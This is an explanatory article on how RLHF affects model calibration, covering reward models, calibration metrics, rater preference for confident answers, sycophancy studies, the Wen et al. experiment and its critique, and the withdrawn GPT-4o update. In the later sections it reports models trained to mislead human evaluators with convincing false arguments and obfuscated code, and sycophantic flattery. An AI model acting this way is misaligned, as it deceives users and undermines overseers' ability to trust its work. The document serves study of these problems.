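# Training on human preferences and the calibration of confidently wrong answers

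## How human preferences become a reward, and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and the method became widely known when ChatGPT came out later that year.

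Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain, and a language model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A related property, discrimination, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

People who use a language model often cannot tell whether an answer is right by reading it, and they may have only the model's apparent confidence to help them decide which answers to check. Many raters are in the same position, and they may favour a confident tone for its own sake. So it matters how training on their choices affects the confidence that users later rely on.

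### From raw text to paired comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), stops after giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

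Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts (the texts the model responds to) in this step. But good examples are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone have no single correct answer to imitate. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing one that is better than both.

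Researchers made this observation before applying it to chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and learned a reward from their choices. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and reported that people asked for an absolute number had trouble making fine distinctions consistently.

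*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of one of these comparisons from PRISM, a public collection of them. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer, which is correct, longer and more hedged than the first. Any of those differences could explain the choice. The record contains only the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, with no field for whether either answer is true or whether the rater knew.

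### From comparisons to a score

To turn picks into a score, most RLHF work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It makes the chance that a rater prefers one answer a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that won the comparison, y_l the one that lost, and r(x, y) the score of answer y to prompt x. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

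The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. It trains by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol φ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, 𝒟 for the preference data, and 𝔼 for an average over that data. A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Training shifts the scores until pairs with a high loss are rare.

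Suppose that 73 of 100 raters prefer one answer to another. The loss for that pair is lowest when the preferred answer scores about 1 higher, because σ(1) is about 0.73. So a difference in reward is a kind of forecast of which answer raters will pick, and a reward model can be well or badly calibrated about those picks. The difference indicates which answer is true only to the extent that raters pick true answers.

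The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between them, and so the loss, unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. A reward of 3 therefore means that an answer is 3 points better than one scoring 0 on the same prompt, as judged by the people who compared answers, not that it is probably correct.

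For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same ranking are so similar that the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed each prompt's pairs as one unit instead. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with 70%, close to the roughly 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

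Christiano and colleagues also corrected the Bradley-Terry model by assuming a 10% chance that any response was random. Under the original model, a rater almost never picks the worse option when the gap in quality is large enough, but real people make mistakes at some steady rate however large the gap is.

Finally, the reward model has to score text that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where voters choose from a short, fixed list of candidates. Raters see only a tiny sample of an unlimited number of possible answers, and the reward model must generalize from their choices to all the others. The loss doesn't specify whether the model should rely on accuracy, length, an assured tone or other features, as long as the features it uses predict the raters' choices.

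### Optimising against the score

In the last step the language model trains against the reward model. In this setting the literature calls the language model the policy, written π, and treats it as a probability distribution over answers. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual objective is:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

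The first term is the average score that the reward model r_φ, which stays fixed, gives to answers y that the policy π_θ, with parameters θ, writes to prompts x. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence 𝔻_KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is 0 when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence.

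For a single answer the quantity to maximise comes to

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If β is 0.1, for example, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.23 points of reward. If it scores a full point above the alternatives, the penalty is smaller than the advantage, and the policy keeps moving away from its starting point.

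Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep some variety in the answers and to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their style experiments, the penalty also kept the text coherent while the raters judged style. No term in the objective directly measures whether y is correct or whether the policy's confidence in y is deserved. The objective can favor correct answers only through the reward model. Accurate confidence can come from the reward model too, or from what the penalty preserves of the starting model.

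The standard algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers that of answers that did worse. Large updates can make a policy much worse, so PPO compares each choice's new probability with its old one and clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving further in one round gains nothing. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping to that range averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

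*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) distinguishes PPO's clipping from the RLHF penalty. Clipping restrains each version of the policy relative to the version just before it, while the penalty ties every version to the same fixed reference model. With clipping alone, the policy could take many small steps and end up far from where it began.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in place of human raters. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Training on preferences can therefore make false statements rarer, but these results don't show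 whether the model expresses less confidence in its remaining false statements than in its true ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that at the optimum an answer's reward equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the policy's probabilities can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. Training then needs only the preference pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

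According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems repeatedly update their preference data and reward models. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer post-training process that also includes SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from checking answers to problems with verifiable solutions, as in mathematics or code. A difference in calibration between a base model and the finished product therefore reflects all of post-training, and attributing it to preferences requires comparing the model before and after the preference stage.

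### Reading a model's confidence

Measuring calibration requires a confidence value for each answer, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the model's internal probabilities from the confidence it states in words and from behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer.

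Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence in an answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and longer answers get even lower values, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which brings the three-token example back to 0.9. The method is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the model's probability for that letter is its confidence.

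**Agreement among repeated samples.** Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. A model might give probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to a full sentence saying so. The total probability on Paris is then 0.95, though no single phrasing gets more than 0.5. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask the same question many times, use another language model to group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If nine in ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 90%.

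A model's stated confidence is the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, as in "I am 80% sure". Asking works for almost any task, but the figure changes with the wording of the request. The figure is also generated text like any other, and the model may have learned to write "80%" for reasons that have little to do with its chances of being right.

A model's wording can indicate its confidence, whether the response is hedged with "I think" or "it may be that", is a refusal, or is an unqualified assertion. Most users judge the model's confidence from phrases like these, though turning them into numbers requires further interpretation.

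A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence percentages are not, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies which confidence signal. The distinction matters particularly in preference training because raters and reward models see the text, so their choices can directly reward or punish a hedge or a stated percentage. They don't compare token probabilities or agreement among samples, which change because training changes the policy.

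### Three measures

Every measure below takes a confidence p_i for each answer and a mark c_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is one bin, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The best score is zero. Because the formula uses the absolute value, underconfidence counts as much as overconfidence.

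The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 95% gives 0.27. This property makes the Brier score a candidate for a training reward as well as a measure.

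AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here p⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and p⁻ is the confidence of a wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance level. Only the order of the confidences matters, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change AUROC.

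Model developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such figures in any of them. They present the check as an illustration and say they may have missed some.

### Two models with seventy right answers

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every answer. Model B's is 95% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one.

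| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 70 right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.275 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.194 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two bins. Its answers at 95% confidence are all right, a gap of 0.05, and its answers at 80% confidence are all wrong, a gap of 0.80. Weighting these gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.275. Putting both groups in one bin would lower it to 0.205, which is one reason to be wary of comparing ECE across papers. Model B does better on AUROC because all its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones, while model A's answers are all tied. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong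 ones, and it slightly favors model B.

Which model is more useful depends on whether the user knows how model B assigns confidence. A user who knows this can check every answer below 90% and catch all 30 errors without checking any right answers. Relabelling B's 95% as 100% and its 80% as 0% would make it perfect on all three measures. No relabelling can separate model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same confidence. But a user who takes model B's numbers at face value will expect 24 of the 30 answers marked 80% to be right, when all 30 are wrong.

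Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems right for readers who take a model's stated confidence at face value, but doubtful for anyone who can learn how that confidence relates to accuracy. Their argument for calibration also depends more on discrimination than they acknowledge. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one that flags its errors. But such a model could state 90% confidence on every answer and be perfectly calibrated without flagging any errors.

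"Confidently wrong" therefore means something different under each measure. Under ECE it describes a group of answers, such as those given with 95% confidence when clearly fewer than 95% are right. A single wrong answer at 95% is not a calibration error, because one in twenty such answers should be wrong. Under the Brier score each wrong answer adds a penalty equal to the square of its confidence, which is 0.90 at 95% and 0.25 at 50%. Under AUROC an answer is confidently wrong if it has higher confidence than answers that are right. Model B has no such answers, even though it gives 30 wrong answers with 80% confidence.

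ECE can therefore fall without a model getting better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A third model with the same 70 right answers that states 95% on everything has an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. Training it to say 70% instead lowers its ECE to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 and a user still can't tell which 30 answers to check. The same training also lowers model B's ECE to 0, but its AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so its confidence no longer helps a user find the wrong answers. If an experiment reports only ECE before and after training, readers can't tell these cases from a real improvement.

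## How raters judge confident answers they cannot check

A rater comparing two answers has to pick one, even if she doesn't know which is true. Checking a claim takes time and sometimes expertise she doesn't have, while tone, length and fluency are obvious at a glance. Judging by tone is reasonable with people, who often do know a fact when they sound sure of it, but a language model can write a false sentence as firmly as a true one. A rater who judges its answers by tone therefore rewards firm wording, and her choice doesn't indicate which answer is true.

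### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much tone affects people's judgements of model outputs. They first examined what an overall quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers marked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, far more than factual errors or misstatements of the supplied text.

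Crowdworkers also agreed with one another least about factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some irrelevant answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. There was no reason for these answers to be less accurate, and crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but they still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer affects how they judge each of its qualities.

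For the main experiment, the three authors varied the tone of the answers by giving the model an instruction that the crowdworkers could not see. One version asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, as if from someone very knowledgeable. Another asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain answer, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contains, the authors annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and used their own counts as the standard.

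Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than Hosking and colleagues did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers got one comparison backwards, finding more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. Complicated language did not have the same effect on the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, although the researchers had expected that it might.

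Hosking and colleagues admit that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also changed more than the model's confidence, because it told the model to be defensive and raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, though the result holds when refusals are excluded. A model that hedged only its doubtful claims would read quite differently from one told to sound unfamiliar with everything.

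Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward tone, because better answers may come across as more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary, which seems right, because the models differed in many ways besides their preference training.

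### Well-written agreement with a false belief

A rater may also have to choose between a correction and a persuasive defence of a mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied this choice in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first looked for sycophancy in existing preference data. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using those labels correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most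 predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding further. It examines three preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers when the user is right.

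In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, which says that the user is wrong and gives no details
- an explained correction, which also gives the reasons
- a sycophantic reply, which argues convincingly that the user is right.

The sycophantic replies were unusually strong. For each misconception a model wrote 4,096 of them, and a reward model picked the best.

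The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects a preference for detail, since only the sycophantic reply argued for its claim. A correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually preferred it to the sycophantic reply. On the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, the reward model still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

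Sharma and colleagues then showed crowdworkers pairs of sycophantic replies and corrections with explanations. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, without using the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The replies addressed somebody else's mistake, so the sycophantic ones did not flatter the crowdworkers' own beliefs. The crowdworkers were misled by good arguments for false claims they could not check.

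Selecting answers by such preferences leaves many of the errors in place. When a model prompted to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the Claude 2 reward model ranked highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an idealised judge that always preferred truthful replies, the figure was about 25%, so the reward model often ranked a sycophantic reply above a truthful one.

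### When a hedge helps the reader

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and led them to accept those answers less often. Lower acceptance is useful only if the answers people stop accepting are mostly wrong, and Poelitz and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes lower acceptance of wrong answers from lower acceptance of right ones.

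The task was a puzzle in which one person describes a piece and an AI system, GPT-4.1, picks it out and places it. The study's 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the describer's point of view, judged whether the model had chosen the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move. The model was right only about 36% of the time in these recordings. Each participant saw one of five versions.

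| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Apparent confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description plus hedges on known wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Original message with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 83 |

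Participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often when they saw only the original message. A description of the piece helped because they could compare it with what the person had asked for. Hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones reduced acceptance of wrong moves to about the level reached when participants could see the board.

Placing those hedges required knowing which moves were wrong. A deployed system would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty, so in another version the researchers placed hedges according to how widely the model spread its stated belief over the possible pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Participants became nearly as doubtful overall as with the earlier hedges, but were no better at telling right from wrong than with the description alone. Acceptance of the right moves that carried a hedge fell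 from 87% to 49%, although that comparison rests on few moves. So the benefit came from putting hedges in the right places rather than from sounding modest.

The study also bears on what preference training would reward, though Poelitz and colleagues did not set out to test that. Participants accepted 59% of the wrong moves that the researchers later hedged when they saw only a description, and 34% when they also saw the hedge. This helps the user, but if acceptance were the training reward, hedging would lower the scores of both wrong and right moves, and the model would do best to drop hedges altogether. In a paired comparison, a rater who notices a mistake may well prefer the version that admitted doubt, so the effect of training would depend heavily on how often raters notice mistakes.

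### A model of occasional checking

A small invented model shows how much. Two answers make the same claim, one confidently and one with a hedge, and the claim has probability p of being right. The rater checks it with probability q. If she checks, the confident version wins when the claim is right and the hedged version wins when it is wrong. If she doesn't check, she goes by tone and picks the confident version with probability a. The confident version then wins with probability

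$$P(\text{confident wins}) = qp + (1-q)a$$

Suppose a rater reads a claim that has a 40% chance of being right. She checks such claims 30% of the time, and when she does, she picks the confident version only if the claim is right. When she doesn't check, she picks the confident version 70% of the time. Overall, she picks it 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61 of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score advantage of about 0.45 for asserting a claim that is probably false.

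Setting the winning probability to one half gives the break-even point, the chance of being right above which confidence wins most comparisons:

$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{2} - \Big(a - \frac{1}{2}\Big)\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If raters had no preference for confident answers (a = 0.5), the break-even point would be 50% no matter how rarely they checked. A preference for confidence lowers the break-even point in proportion to the ratio of unchecked to checked answers. The table holds a at 0.7.

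| How often the rater checks | Confident version wins if right | Confident version wins if wrong | Break-even chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 63% | none: confidence always pays |
| 30% | 79% | 49% | about 3% |
| 50% | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| 90% | 97% | 7% | about 48% |

When raters check 30% of the time, a confident wrong answer wins almost half of its comparisons with a hedged one. The score penalty for asserting a falsehood is then about 0.04, compared with about 2.6 when raters check 90% of the time. If they check less than about 29% of the time, the confident answer wins most comparisons even if its claim is certainly false.

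Even at 30% checking, the preference data contain some information about truth, because confident right answers win more often than confident wrong ones. The gap between the two win rates always equals q. A reward model might learn from that gap if it could tell right answers from wrong ones; otherwise it will learn only the average advantage of sounding sure. A later section looks at how reward models score stated confidence.

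No study cited here measures a or q, and 0.7 is just a convenient value. The model also assumes that checks never fail and that tone doesn't affect whether the rater checks. The results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that the second assumption is too optimistic, since crowdworkers caught fewer errors in assertive answers. Even if a rater checked everything, her choices between these two versions would reward a language model only for judging whether a claim is more likely right than wrong, not for distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% one.

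### Training that makes wrong answers harder to catch

The experiments so far show what raters prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would raise human approval faster than it raised correctness. They trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked people to evaluate the models' outputs.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

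For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in training: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to prompts they wrote. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so the researchers built a substitute. Evaluators in a pilot had usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the substitute gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human evaluations, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 for full correctness.

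The starting models had about 7 billion parameters each and had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the tasks. Wen and colleagues trained them further with PPO, then had people judge outputs from before and after that training without telling them which were which. For QuALITY, they hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, they hired 10 computer science and electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and no one saw the same question twice.

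Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose and evaluators made more mistakes. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
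| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgement is worse than guessing. On QuALITY, evaluators also gave full confidence to more of the wrong answers after training. On APPS, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that hard programs often contain bugs. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence levels as true probabilities, since the payments discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure.

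The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific QuALITY reward, 76% with the general one and 90% on APPS, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the result. Evaluators also didn't try less hard after training. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on programs written after training and tested them a little more.

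Changes in the outputs suggest how people were misled. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator gave a set of invented economic statistics as her reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

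As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imitation rewards. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to matter more than PPO itself.

### The dispute over the reward design

The best-known criticism of the experiment is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had meant to build on the experiment. They reviewed the code and concluded that bugs could explain much of the result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

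Their main objection is that the QuALITY reward models were not given the passage. The models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, none of which could show which answer was true, so q was zero in the checking model above. In the earlier work that supplied the human judgements, people who couldn't read the whole text had other help, such as debates between two models and a tool that verified quotations.

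The model in training usually didn't see enough of the passage either, because the code cut each one to a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set no longer contained enough to answer the question. The starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and after PPO the models gave the same letter in about 98% of cases. A model that cannot find the right answer can still earn reward by making a better argument for whichever letter it picks.

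The critics then repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and some of the original pattern depended on other details of the setup.

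On APPS, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the critics' forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage because real raters with limited time can't check a long document for every answer. The critics answer that the paper never mentions this choice and presents its setup as standard practice.

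The reply's point about raters is reasonable. A passage of 5,000 tokens is somewhat under 4,000 words, and at 250 words a minute, a person reads about 750 words in three minutes. The evaluators couldn't have read most of the passage, and many paid raters probably face something similar. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can still look up a quotation. The experiment's reward model had no passage, so it could check less than the people it was meant to imitate. Wen and colleagues list the time limits among their study's limitations and suggest repeating it with more and less capable evaluators.

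In their rerun, the critics measured accuracy but ran no human evaluations, so they don't know whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers easier or harder to catch than before. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. The critics also did not rerun the task-specific or programming experiments.

The QuALITY figures are therefore good evidence that training on a reward that doesn't depend on factual accuracy produces more persuasive errors, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in a well-built system. The APPS result is stronger evidence because its reward was based on a check of the programs, though too shallow a one, and the model learned to pass the kind of check that people make.

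### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on sycophancy*, explaining that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

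These ratings differ from crowdworkers' comparisons. A user rates a single answer to her own question, often with no alternative beside it, and she may hold the belief that the answer should correct. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment had no such stake and still made mistakes. OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, may have contributed in combination.

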